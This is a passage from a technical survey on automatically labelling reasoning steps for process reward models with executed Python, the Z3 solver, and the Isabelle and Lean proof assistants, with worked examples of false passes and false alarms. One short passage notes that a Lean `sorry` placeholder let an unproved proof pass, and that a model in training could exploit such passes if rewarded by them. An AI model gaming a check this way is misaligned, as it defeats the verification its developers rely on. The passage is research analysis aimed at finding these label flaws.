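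Zhong and colleagues tested how much the code contributes by moving its calculation and constraint checks to the model judge. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, the share of correct answers fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems. The same model also scored 83.3% with no verification. In robot-planning tasks, with 100 trials at each size, success fell from 82% to 77% in large worlds and from 91% to 84% in medium ones, but rose from 98% to 99% in small ones. The samples are small, but most of the results favour running the code.

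The combined system still makes a fair number of mistakes on easy material. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, it accepted 9.7% of the cases that contained an error and rejected 11.4% of those that didn't. The published figures don't break these mistakes down by source, but Python is unlikely to get grade-school arithmetic wrong, so most of the mistakes probably come from the translation or the judge.

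### Requiring a program and a judge to agree

A checker and a model judge can also label the same step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, kept a label only if the two agreed. They needed the labels to train a classifier that detects errors from a model's internal computations instead of its text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote step-by-step solutions to arithmetic expressions with 3 to 10 operators and to Boolean expressions built from True, False, "and", "or" and "not".

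Their program checks the whole remaining expression instead of one calculation. After each step, they prompt the model to write out what the original expression has become. If the expression was (3 + 5) × 2 and the first step calculated 3 + 5 = 8, the model should write 8 × 2. The program evaluates both versions, finds 16 each time and labels the step correct.

This catches some errors that recomputing a step would miss. In one of their examples, the original expression was:

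`not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))`

The original expression has the value False. In step 2, the model copied it but misplaced the brackets, so "not" applied only to the first half and the value became True. Comparing the values of the two expressions reveals the mistake. Recomputing the calculations would not, because step 2 contains none and the final step, "True or True = True", is correct.

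The comparison can also pass a wrong expression that happens to have the right value. If the model turned (2 + 2) × 3 into 2 × 2 × 3, both would equal 12. This is more likely with Boolean expressions, because they have only two possible values. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues acknowledge that such coincidences occasionally occur.

The second label came from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger model, which received the original expression, its correct value, the earlier steps and the step to judge. After filtering, 155,434 arithmetic steps and 126,624 Boolean steps remained. The paper does not report how many steps the filter removed, but notes in a footnote that the filter was more likely to remove ambiguous incorrect steps.

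A rough calculation suggests that the arithmetic data lost most of its errors. The researchers generated 10,000 expressions at each of four difficulty levels, and Llama 3.1 8B got about 23% of the final answers wrong on average. If they used every solution, over 9,000 had a wrong answer, and each of those should contain a first error. Yet only 1.2% of the remaining steps, or about 1,900, are labelled incorrect. Other stages may have removed some of the errors. Still, the errors that survive such a filter are likely to be the more obvious ones, so a model trained on them has few subtle mistakes to learn from.

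The researchers also had people check about 700 steps. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 84.1% of them, close to the 87.3% agreement between human annotators. Most of the disagreements were about steps after the first error, so the researchers discarded all steps after that error. They would have kept only steps 1 and 2 of the cinema solution.

### Running code to inform a judge

In some reward-model projects, code runs at every step but doesn't set the labels. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that analyzes each step, writes Python to check the step, reads the code's output, and then judges the step. The training labels came from rollouts. A step counted as correct if continuations from it reached the known answer at least 0.8 times as often as continuations from just before it.

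Zhao, Liu and colleagues used executed code when they produced the written analyses for training. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote an analysis and a Python check for each step. A program ran the code and added its output to the text, and QwQ-32B continued from there. If the output contradicted the analysis, QwQ-32B usually rechecked its reasoning until the two agreed. At the end it gave the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none. They kept a solution only if this verdict matched the rollout labels at every step, and discarded about 51% of the data.

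For step 2 of the cinema solution, Python would print 215, which should lead QwQ-32B to name step 2 as the first error. If the rollouts also put the first error there, the solution would stay in the data with its labels unchanged. If the rollouts had marked step 2 correct, because the continuations often corrected the mistake, the solution would be thrown out rather than relabeled.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues then tested how much the code helped the trained 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench, which are high only if a model both finds errors and accepts solutions that have none. Each score combines eight verdicts per step.

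| Trained to write | When scoring a step | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and code | Writes both and runs the code | 80.5 |
| Analysis and code | Writes both but does not run the code | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code | Writes the analysis only | 79.3 |
| Analysis only | Writes the analysis | 78.8 |
| Code only | Writes the code and runs it | 69.6 |
| Code only | Writes the code but does not run it | 64.2 |

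Running the code adds 5.4 points when the model uses only code, but only 0.6 when it also writes an analysis. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from the written analysis. But every row of the table uses labels from the same pipeline, so the table measures how much code helps a model judge a step, not whether the labels would have been worse if QwQ-32B had never run any code.

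*rStar-Math*, a system by Guan and colleagues, also pairs each step with code. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a small language model writes an explanation and executable Python for every step. The system generates many solutions by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries alternative next steps and uses rollouts to connect them to final answers. The survey describes the steps as "verified through code execution" and reports that the code's pass-or-fail results help train the reward model. Code that runs successfully only weakly verifies a step unless the system also compares the output with the step's claim, and the survey mentions no such comparison. After four rounds of generating solutions and retraining, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 90.0% on MATH. The survey gives no result for a version without code, so it is unclear how much of this score came from execution.

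*SCI-PRM* (2026) does use execution to decide some labels, for scientific problems whose solutions call tools, including a Python interpreter. A step automatically gets a negative label if its code has a syntax error, crashes or times out. Rollouts decide the other labels, with a model judge checking whether the solution chose a suitable tool, gave it the right inputs and used its output properly. Like SVIP's relevance label, the automatic rule catches only code that fails to run.

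### Steps in reasoning about programs

Executing code can also determine whether a chain of reasoning succeeded when the reasoning is about a program. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that expose bugs. Given a programming problem and a faulty solution, the model must supply an input on which the solution fails and the correct output for that input.

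Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, but it starts with a "largest so far" of 0. The model reasons in three main steps. In the bug analysis, it should notice that the program fails if every number is negative. In the test design, it might choose the list −3, −1. In the output prediction, it should give −1. The researchers run the faulty program, which returns 0, and a correct reference program, which returns −1. The test succeeds because the prediction matches the reference program's output and the faulty program's output differs. A test with the list 3, 1 would fail even with the right prediction, since both programs return 3.

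These runs reliably check the finished test, but they don't check the bug analysis. To label single steps, Gan and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each one and ran the resulting tests. They generally marked a step as positive if the success rate after it was at least 0.9 times the rate before it. (For a first step, or after a success rate of zero, they required half of the continuations to succeed.) This rule is sensitive with only eight continuations. A drop from eight successes to seven gives a ratio of 0.875, so the step gets a negative label even though a single unlucky continuation could explain the drop.

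They therefore had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, also judge every step, and kept a chain of reasoning only if the judge agreed with all of its labels. This removed 58% of the steps, leaving 69,400 of 165,700. The share of positive labels fell only from 55.9% to 53.9%, so this filter did not strip out the wrong steps as the arithmetic filter seems to have done. One reason may be that nearly half the steps were already negative before filtering. Yang and colleagues conclude from comparative studies that such filtering can make automatic labels more reliable, though unfiltered labels can be less reliable than the judgments of models or people.

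Gan and colleagues manually checked 450 step labels from 150 held-out examples and corrected 46 of them (10.2%). The real error rate could be higher, because a reviewer who starts from an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. A reward model trained on the filtered data agreed with the corrected labels 77.1% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that about 57% of these labels were positive, so a model that called every step correct would have scored about 57%. The trained model did clearly better than that, but it was wrong more than twice as often as the automatic labels.

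### Which steps code can execute

Code can check most steps that state a definite result. It can redo arithmetic, expand a product, or substitute a claimed solution back into its equation. It can also check some counting claims by brute force, for example by looping through every three-digit number and counting those divisible by 7.

General claims are harder to check by running code. If a step says that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$, Python can try the first million values. This would find any counterexample among those values, but it could not prove the claim for every $n$. A proof assistant can check the general claim if someone first states it in formal logic.

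Steps that interpret the problem are harder still to check with code, because their correctness depends on what the words mean. Even grade-school problems have many such steps. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues found that the steps of GSM8K solutions were "not always programmatically verifiable", so they used the judge instead of the program for all 8,737 GSM8K labels.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the checking was done by code. For COMPUTE steps, they report a mechanical share of 80.7% on AIME 2025, between 62.3% and 71.2% on robot planning, and 2.8% on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. They don't say what total these are percentages of. They list constraint checks separately, and for small planning tasks the two percentages total more than 100%, so the figures probably refer to checks of steps alone.

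Even on that reading, 80.7% probably overstates how much of an ordinary solution code can check, because the prompts told the models to break their reasoning into the smallest possible steps and to use mathematical expressions wherever they could, and AIME answers are always whole numbers. The figure is also a share of checks rather than mistakes. Strong models rarely make simple arithmetic errors, so their mistakes may well be concentrated in the remaining fifth.

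## Checking steps with logic solvers and proof assistants

Logic solvers and proof assistants can settle general claims that running code can only test case by case. A logic solver searches for a way to make every formula in a set true at once, and a proof assistant accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Both are stricter than an interpreter because they test whether a step follows from its premises, so they reject even a true conclusion if it is drawn from premises that don't support it.

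Logic solvers and proof assistants also need each step in formal language. FoVer, by Kamoi and colleagues, has models write whole solutions in formal language, then trains the reward model on those formal steps. LeanPRM, by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues and released in October 2026, has a model write each step in both English and the language of the proof assistant Lean, then trains the reward model on the English version.

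### Testing a step by satisfiability

Suppose a problem states that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. C follows if it is true in every situation where these premises are true. To check this, one gives a solver the premises and the negation of C, and the solver searches for an assignment of "true" and "false" to A, B and C that makes all four statements true. If no such assignment exists, C follows.

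Since "A implies B" means the same as "not A, or B", the formula for the whole problem is:

$$(\neg A \lor B) \land (\neg B \lor C) \land A \land \neg C$$

A must be true, so B must be true, and so C must be true, but the last term requires C to be false. The formula is unsatisfiable, so C follows from the premises.

People normally use solvers this way to check a whole answer. Kamoi and colleagues run the same test on single steps. In their example, a model gets from the premises to C in two steps:

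| Step | Inference | Formula for the solver | Satisfiable? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From A → B and A, conclude B | $(\neg A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B$ | No | 1 |
| 2 | From B and A → B, conclude C | $B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C$ | Yes | 0 |

Step 2 fails because its formula is true when B is true and C is false, whatever the value of A. That assignment is a counterexample, a situation in which the cited premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. The step should have cited "B implies C". Because C follows from the full set of premises, this solution would have passed a check of its final answer.

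### Logic puzzles and Z3

Half of FoVer's training data comes from FLDx2, a collection of logic puzzles written in symbols. Each puzzle lists facts and a hypothesis, and the task is to prove the hypothesis, disprove it or declare it unknown. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, wrote the solutions after seeing six worked examples. Each line of a solution cites facts or earlier results and states a new result.

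Kamoi and colleagues check steps with Z3, a solver that also handles predicates and phrases such as "for all x", within the parts of first-order logic where a procedure can always decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They first discard solutions that Z3 cannot parse. Their code then turns each line of the remaining solutions into a separate problem, with the cited facts as premises and the line's result as the conclusion.

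In one of their published examples, the hypothesis is "not B". The first step of the solution only repeats fact 7, which it cites, so it is labeled "correct" even though it makes no progress. The second step cites fact 6 as proof of "not B", but fact 6 is "not BA", where BA is a different predicate, so the step is labeled "incorrect". Its conclusion is still true, because fact 14 is "not A and not B". The step fails only because it cites the wrong fact.

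### Word problems and Isabelle

The other half of the data comes from word problems at the level of GSM8K, and the checker is Isabelle, a proof assistant. Qwen 2.5 7B translates each problem into a theorem, with the problem's conditions as assumptions and a candidate answer as the statement to prove. The model then writes a proof in small steps.

By default, Isabelle stops at the first error, so one run gives no labels for later steps. Kamoi and colleagues instead run Isabelle once per step. In each run, they insert `sorry`, a keyword that Isabelle accepts in place of a missing proof, in every step except the one they are testing.

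The cinema solution, with its slip of 225 sold seats instead of 215, shows how this works. Leaving out the distributor's share, a theorem with the second step under test could look like this:

```isabelle
theorem cinema:
  assumes "(seats::nat) = 14 * 18"
    and "(sold::nat) = seats - 37"
    and "(takings::nat) = sold * 9"
  shows "takings = 2025"
proof -
  have "seats = 252"
    sorry
  then have "sold = 225"
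    using assms by simp
  then have "takings = 2025"
    sorry
  thus ?thesis
    sorry
qed
```

The line `using assms by simp` makes Isabelle try to prove the claim from the assumptions by simplification. Since 252 − 37 is 215, the proof attempt fails and the step gets the label 0.

Kamoi and colleagues also use `sorry` to filter out badly written proofs before labeling. If every step contains `sorry` and Isabelle still reports an error, the error must lie in the notation. One generated proof failed because it used × for multiplication, where Isabelle expects an asterisk.

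The label records only whether the given command proves the claim, so a true claim fails if simplification can't prove it, though this is probably uncommon with grade-school arithmetic. Isabelle also can't check whether the theorem matches the original word problem, and one of the published training examples mistranslates a problem about ages.

The labelling takes little compute because neither tool needs a graphics processor. Z3 processed all the logic data in under ten minutes, and Isabelle took about three seconds per step.

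### As if the other steps were right

Under the independent convention, one tests the third step of the cinema proof by moving `sorry` to the second step. Isabelle then assumes that 225 seats were sold and accepts takings of \$2,025.

The assumptions still imply, however, that the cinema sold 215 seats, so Isabelle now has two contradictory values for the same quantity. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Isabelle could also accept takings of \$7. The same can happen with Z3 if a step cites a false intermediate result together with a fact that contradicts it. It is unclear how many of FoVer's labels this affects, but a "correct" label after an error is weaker evidence than one before it.

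Testing steps separately can also miss faults in how they fit together. Kamoi and colleagues give an example with the premises B, "B implies C" and "C implies A", and the hypothesis A. A solution derives C, assumes A, and then concludes that A is proved. Each inference is valid on its own, but the argument is circular. Kamoi and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding solutions that make temporary assumptions, which also rules out proofs by contradiction. They suggest that future versions could also check the whole solution and mark the last step wrong if that check fails.

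The finished dataset, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 labelled steps. Of these, 20,000 come from the logic puzzles, half from each model, and 20,000 come from the word problems, all from Qwen 2.5 7B. In each group, 50% of the steps are errors. Kamoi and colleagues chose that balance for training, so it doesn't show how often the models make mistakes. Each entry is a solution up to a certain step, and both the 50% figure and the training loss apply only to the last step shown.

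The reward model therefore trains on lines such as `then have "sold = 225" using assms by simp`, rather than on sentences such as "that is 225 sold seats". FoVer relies on this training transferring to steps written in ordinary language.

### A sentence for every Lean step

Lean is a proof assistant with a large library of formal mathematics called Mathlib. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the available hypotheses and the goals still to prove, and tactics change this state until no goals remain. Whether a step is acceptable therefore depends on the state when it is used. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a mathematically true step can still be unusable, for example because it mentions an object that the proof hasn't introduced.

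When the solutions are themselves Lean proofs, researchers don't need a trained reward model. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train a model to write proofs, using the result of Lean's check on each tactic directly as the reward. For proofs in English, researchers need a way to connect the results of Lean's checks to the sentences.

Asking a model to write a complete Lean proof after its English reasoning doesn't work well. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested this as a baseline on logic problems. The model's outputs earned the reward for a verified proof 13.77% of the time on one test set and 4.35% on a harder one. The proofs that compiled were usually a single catch-all command, which can't show which sentence of the reasoning was wrong.

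Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead require a separate Lean step for each sentence. They start with about 17,800 theorems, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory, that other groups had already stated in Lean, so the model has to formalise only its own steps. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for most theorems and Claude Opus 4.8 for an earlier subset. The model writes the whole proof in one pass, as numbered pairs of an English sentence and a Lean step.

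They prompt the model to write sentences that form a complete proof when read in order, so that a mathematician could follow it without seeing any Lean. They also tell it not to hide the main argument behind one powerful tactic. If a sentence contains a word such as "tactic", "compiler" or "solver", they have the model generate the proof again.

One training example concerns the theorem that, for every exponent $k \geq 2$ and every bound $N$, some number $n$ greater than $N$ divides the sum of the $k$-th powers of its divisors. The table paraphrases the model's sentences.

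| Step | English | Lean | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let N be any bound. | `intro N` | 1 |
| 2 | Try n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | `use 1` | 1 |
| 3 | We must show that 1 exceeds N and that the divisibility holds. | `constructor` | 1 |
| 4 | Try to show that 1 exceeds N. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | 0 |
| 5 | The sum of powers is 1, which 1 divides. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | 0 |

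Step 4 fails because 1 is not greater than every possible N. Step 5 is true, but under the first-error convention its label is also 0. A human annotator might well have marked step 2 as the first error, since the proof cannot succeed with n = 1. Lean accepts step 2 because a proof may use any number as a candidate, and it rejects the proof only at step 4, where the candidate has to meet the bound.

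### Separating bad mathematics from bad Lean

A Lean step can fail even when its English sentence is correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore make a second model call after Lean has checked the proof. The model sees the theorem, the steps and Lean's output, and chooses one of four verdicts:

- "Correct" means that the proof compiled and the English matches the Lean. Every step gets a positive label.
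- "Reasoning error" means that the proof failed because the argument is false, unjustified or incomplete. The model names the first bad step, where the negative labels begin. If the argument merely stops too soon, the last step counts as the first bad one.
- "Repair" means that only the syntax failed. The model gets one chance to fix it, for example by adding a missing parenthesis or correcting the name of a theorem. It may not add facts or switch to a different tactic, and the proof stays in the data only if it then compiles.
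- "Discard" covers malformed output, badly posed theorems, and proofs in which the English and the Lean describe different mathematics.

The labels therefore depend on the model as well as Lean. A proof is labeled fully correct only if it passes both checks. If it fails in Lean, the model classifies whether the failure counts as a mathematical error.

For each reasoning error, the model also chooses one of ten classes. Six describe mathematical faults and four describe failures of formalisation:

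| Class | What went wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | A claim has no support from earlier steps | Mathematical |
| Invalid inequality bound | A bound points the wrong way or lacks justification | Mathematical |
| Bad witness or construction | The chosen example or construction doesn't work | Mathematical |
| Missing case or side condition | The argument leaves out a case or condition it needs | Mathematical |
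| Algebraic identity error | An algebraic manipulation is false or invalid | Mathematical |
| Modular or divisibility error | The reasoning about remainders or divisors is wrong | Mathematical |
| Theorem misapplication | A known result doesn't apply as stated | Formalisation |
| Wrong rewrite direction | A substitution is invalid or runs backwards | Formalisation |
| Automation misuse | An automatic tactic can't prove what the step needs | Formalisation |
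| Other | None of the above fits | Formalisation |

The classes overlap. In the example above, the model classified the attempt to prove that 1 exceeds N as an invalid inequality bound, though "bad witness" would fit at least as well.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was in one of the four formalisation classes, because a blind audit by another model had judged most of the failing steps in those classes sound. This removed a little over a third of the incorrect proofs. One of them was an attempt to show that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. The third step uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but its Lean line names the theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib doesn't accept. It looks like a syntax repair could have fixed this, but the second model call classified it as a theorem misapplication.

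After this and some smaller filters, 10,634 proofs remained, of which 6,370 are correct and 4,264 incorrect. They contain 152,005 labelled steps, or about 14 per proof.

The correct and incorrect proofs come mostly from different sources. NuminaMath-LEAN, from which the researchers selected hard problems, supplies 93% of the incorrect proofs, while Lean-Workbook, which they didn't filter by difficulty, supplies 75% of the correct ones. A reward model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the kind of problem without checking the proof. To prevent this, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeat the rarer kind of proof within each source until correct and incorrect proofs are equally common. Lean-Workbook has fewer than 300 incorrect proofs, which they repeat about 17 times each on average, so the reward model trains on little variety among that source's mistakes.

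### Why the writer never sees Lean's output

Systems that write formal proofs often use the proof assistant's error messages to improve their next attempt. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues withhold these messages because a model that saw them would fix its mistakes or give up, leaving fewer genuine errors to label. Asking for faulty proofs or inserting errors into correct ones would also produce errors to label, but deliberate errors tend to look artificial, as Kamoi and colleagues say of earlier datasets made that way, and a reward model could learn to spot them by that artificial look.

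LeanPRM always prompts the model to write a proof and never to make a mistake, though the prompt allows mathematically wrong attempts. Many of the theorems are hard enough that the model fails without being told to. The second model call receives Lean's output but can change only the syntax of the Lean steps, so the English stays as the model first wrote it.

A comparison with an earlier version of the pipeline suggests that the blind procedure helps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues remove incorrect proofs in which the failing step includes a phrase that points out the error, such as "does not follow". This filter removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from their earlier "joint" procedure but only 2.3% of those from the blind one. A reward model trained on the earlier proofs could have learned to look for such phrases.

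The filter only looks for certain phrases, so it misses some confessions. In the proof that tries n = 1, the full sentence for step 4 describes the step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". The model evidently identified the step as likely to fail but included it anyway, perhaps because it had to produce a complete proof. The mistake is natural in the sense that nobody asked for it, but a student who believed the proof would not have written the step that way.

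### An earlier verifier trained on Lean's output

Both projects claim to be the first of their kind, but in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) had already trained a step-level model on the output of a proof assistant. They wanted to improve models that translate mathematics from ordinary language into Lean. They had Google's Gemini-Pro-1.5 translate theorems from Mathlib into English, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14,250 of the resulting pairs to translate the English back into Lean.

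This model produces a formal statement and a formal proof. A bad translation of the statement can still compile, so Lu and colleagues include the proof because an error there may reveal that the statement is wrong. They apply the first-error convention to Lean's output and train a verifier on the resulting labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. The verifier selects translations for the translator's next round of training. The improved translator then produces more code for Lean to check, and Lean's output provides new labels for the verifier.

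For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a second verifier on data where every step of an output had the same label, based on whether the whole output compiled. When the verifiers chose among several candidate translations, step labels slightly raised the share of choices that compiled on all three test sets, from 34.1% to 36.1% on basic theorems, from 27.3% to 30.3% on randomly chosen theorems and from 28.1% to 30.1% on ordinary math questions.

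Their labels don't distinguish a misplaced bracket from a false inference. This suits their purpose, since a translator should avoid both, but it would be a serious flaw in LeanPRM, whose reward model is never given the Lean code. Compiling is also only a rough guide to whether a translation is faithful. Lu and colleagues had experts judge 60 translations whose statements all compiled. Those whose proofs also compiled scored 0.75 out of 1 on average, and the rest averaged 0.50.

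The 2024 verifier is a process reward model for formal code, because it scores every step, is trained on Lean's results and helps choose among candidates. Kamoi and colleagues' description of FoVer as the first attempt to train reward models on the output of tools such as Lean is therefore too broad. FoVer's newer contributions are labeling steps independently, including those after the first error, and using the labels to train models that judge reasoning in ordinary language.

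The claim for LeanPRM is narrower and more defensible. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it is the first framework to use Lean to label the steps of natural-language proofs at scale. The 2024 labels are for Lean code, so they don't contradict this. The LeanPRM paper's comparison of methods includes closer precedents. Safe checks each step of a written solution in Lean when scoring it, and LeanTutor checks students' proofs step by step to give them feedback, but neither uses the results to train a verifier.

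## Which errors the automatic labels miss and which they invent

Checking only a step's arithmetic can produce a false pass, where a wrong step is labeled "correct", if the solver calculates correctly from the wrong equation. Suppose a shirt costs \$40 after a 20% discount, and a solver has to find the original price. The solver writes, "Adding the 20% back gives 40 × 1.2 = \$48." Running 40 × 1.2 in Python also gives 48, so the step is labeled "correct". But the original price was \$50, because 20% off \$50 is \$40.

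False passes and false alarms have several causes, and each cause needs a different fix. A better interpreter, for instance, would not help with the shirt example.

### The right sum for the wrong equation

One could catch the mistake by putting \$48 back into the problem and checking whether 48 × 0.8 equals 40. But whoever writes that check needs to understand that the discount applies to the original price. If a model misunderstands this when it solves the problem, it may well misunderstand it again when it writes the check. A proof assistant such as Isabelle has the same weakness. It will prove that the answer is 48 if the formal version of the problem defines the original price as 1.2 times the sale price.

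The separate list of constraints in VeryTrace (Zhong et al.) could catch the mistake. If the list contained `0.8 * original == 40`, code would reject an original price of 48.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a version that reads the problem and translates the solution in a single request. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, a difference of one problem out of 30, and from 94.7% to 88.4% on 150 small planning tasks. On 150 puzzles about family relationships, it rose from 69.3% to 70.7%. They suggest that the family puzzles have few explicit constraints to extract, so the extra request may only add noise. The planning result is the most convincing, but all three results measure the accuracy of final answers after several rounds of repair, not how often the translator dropped or changed a constraint.

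### Tests that accept the wrong answer

Gao and colleagues report one failure of their own SVIP labels. The task is to find the side length of a triangle in a picture, and the reference answer is 10. The last step of the solution takes the triangle's area as 200 and calculates that each side is 20. SVIP labeled this step positive for relevance, logic and attribute.

The step treats the triangle as half a square, so its area $A$ and side $s$ satisfy $A = s^2/2$, which gives

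$$s = \sqrt{2A} = \sqrt{400} = 20.$$

This calculation is correct. A triangle of this shape with sides of 10 has an area of 50, so the mistake is in the area of 200, which presumably came from an earlier step. The code ran, which was enough for the relevance label. A format test might require a positive number, but both the correct 10 and the incorrect 20 would pass. To reject 20, a test would need the true area or the answer itself, and a labelling method that already had the correct intermediate values would have little need for tests.

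Gao and colleagues classify this as an attribute error that SVIP missed. One could also defend the positive labels under the independent convention, because the step follows from the area it starts with. But the sentence gives the length of each side as 20 units, which is false, and a reward model trained on the sentence alongside the picture learns to accept it.

### Perception errors that two models share

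SVIP's cross-check of vision modules fails if both models make the same mistake about the picture. For example, a photograph might show three real apples and a wax one. If the detector returns four apples and a vision-language model also classifies all four regions as apples, the program counts four real apples and every step gets a positive label.

The checking model's average accuracy can be misleading because modules tend to fail on pictures that are dark, cluttered or strange, which are hard for other models too. Suppose a module gets 10% of its values wrong, and the checking model approves 20% of wrong values in a general test. If it approved the module's errors at the same rate, 2% of all values would be undetected errors. If it approved 60% of them, the figure would be 6%. Measuring the actual rate would require collecting the module's real errors and counting how many the checking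 model approves, and Gao and colleagues report no such count.

### A man aged 2,062

Kamoi and colleagues show a training example in which the formal problem is wrong. Its variable names suggest the question is how old Simon was in 2010, given that Jorge was 16 in 2005 and Simon is 24 years older. Simon was 40 in 2005, so the answer should be 45. But the theorem to be proved is that he was 50, and one of its assumptions defines his age in 2010 as his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005).

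These are the last four lines of the generated proof, with Isabelle's labels.

| Claim | Value of the right-hand side | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's current age = 33 + 24 | 57 | 1 |
| Simon's current age = 57 | 57 | 1 |
| Simon's age in 2010 = 57 + (2010 − 2022 + 2005) | 2,062 | 1 |
| Simon's age in 2010 = 57 + 83 | 140 | 0 |

In ordinary arithmetic, the third value would be 2,050. But the theorem declares the ages as natural numbers, and Isabelle's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. This makes 2010 − 2022 equal 0, the bracket 2,005 and the total 2,062.

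The intended formula was probably 57 + (2010 − 2022), which correctly gives 45 in ordinary arithmetic. With natural numbers, however, Isabelle would evaluate even that formula as 57 + 0. A proof that Simon was 45 would then have failed, and a correct step would have received the label "incorrect". The same mistranslation can therefore let a wrong step pass in one solution and make a correct step fail in another.

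The label on the third line is arguably fine for FoVer's own reward models, because the models receive the theorem along with the steps and the line follows from the theorem's assumptions. The label would be a false pass if someone attached it to a sentence in a solution to the original word problem.

### Steps that are valid but don't help

If the solver of the shirt problem wrote that two such shirts would cost \$80, running code would confirm the claim, even though it doesn't help solve the problem. Labeling that step "correct" is accurate if the label means only that the step is true, but misleading if it is supposed to mean that the step makes progress.

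It is harder to judge the label of a step that commits the solution to a dead end. In the LeanPRM proof about divisors, Lean accepted the choice of n = 1, and a reader who blames that step for the later failure would call its label a false pass.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, study the gap between the step that introduces an error and the step where a check first fails. They point out that checking only whether a step follows from earlier ones can't close this gap, because a bad step may look fine until a later step depends on it. They therefore also check whether each step can support the next one. When they suspect a step, they have a model rewrite it, and then they check whether the inconsistency goes away.

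Their checkers are language models, so the results are weak evidence of how often Lean puts a label in the wrong place, but they do suggest when misplaced labels are likely. On an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, a method that only looks backwards scored 99.4% at depth 2 and 46.6% at depth 8, while their own method scored 98.4% and 56.5%. Longer solutions also give a model more chances to misjudge a step, so the gap between the methods is better evidence than the drop in either score. The backward-looking method was one point ahead at depth 2 and about ten points behind at depth 8.

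On grade-school problems from ProcessBench, Wang and colleagues found the first error 0 to 5.8 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Misplaced labels are probably a minor problem in short arithmetic and a larger one in long proofs.

### Sentences that claim more than the code

A sentence in a proof can claim more than its code establishes, as the sentence about the number of mugs on the table did. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues warn their proof writer about sentences such as "we write k = 4q + 1" when the Lean line doesn't establish that. If the line showed only that k is odd, Lean would accept it, and the sentence would get a positive label for a stronger claim that could be false, since 7 is odd but isn't one more than a multiple of 4. The second model call would have to catch the mismatch.

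Lean can also accept a line that proves nothing, because it has the same `sorry` placeholder as Isabelle. The prompt forbids placeholders, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't filter the proofs for them. When they searched the finished data, they found one training proof labelled correct that contained an explicit `sorry`, and they left it in for their experiments. They didn't check whether any proof relies on other results that contain placeholders.

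One bad proof among more than 6,000 is negligible, but a text search that takes seconds would have removed this kind of false pass. A model in training could learn to exploit such passes if anyone used a check that allows them as a reward.

### Crashes that have nothing to do with the reasoning

False alarms in visual programs often come from failures outside the step itself. For example, a block might query an external language model to check whether a dish is Italian, and crash because the service is down. The block then gets a negative relevance label, even though the plan is sensible and the code is correct. The label could be positive if the same program ran an hour later.

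Other crashes do reflect a real mistake, but in an earlier block than the one labeled negative. For example, a detector finds nothing, and later code fails on the empty list. Rerunning crashed programs would remove the random failures with little effort. Correcting the other labels would require tracing the bad value back to the block that produced it.

### Sound mathematics that Lean rejects

A sound Lean step can fail because of a name, as in the discarded LeanPRM proof that $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. The next two steps were also sound, but the first-error convention marked them wrong too, so the name caused three false alarms. Some of the proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept are also open to dispute.

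One example in LeanPRM-Bench, a test set of 200 proofs, concerns the theorem that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof classifies each number by whether each of the nine primes up to 25 appears an even or odd number of times in its factorization, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square.

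Step 5 then counts pairs. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two must share a pattern, so one can set those two aside and repeat. Starting from $n$ numbers, this yields at least $(n - 512)/2$ pairs. Lean rejected the formal version of the step, and the step has the label "incorrect" and the class "unjustified assumption". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree, saying that the written argument doesn't justify the count.

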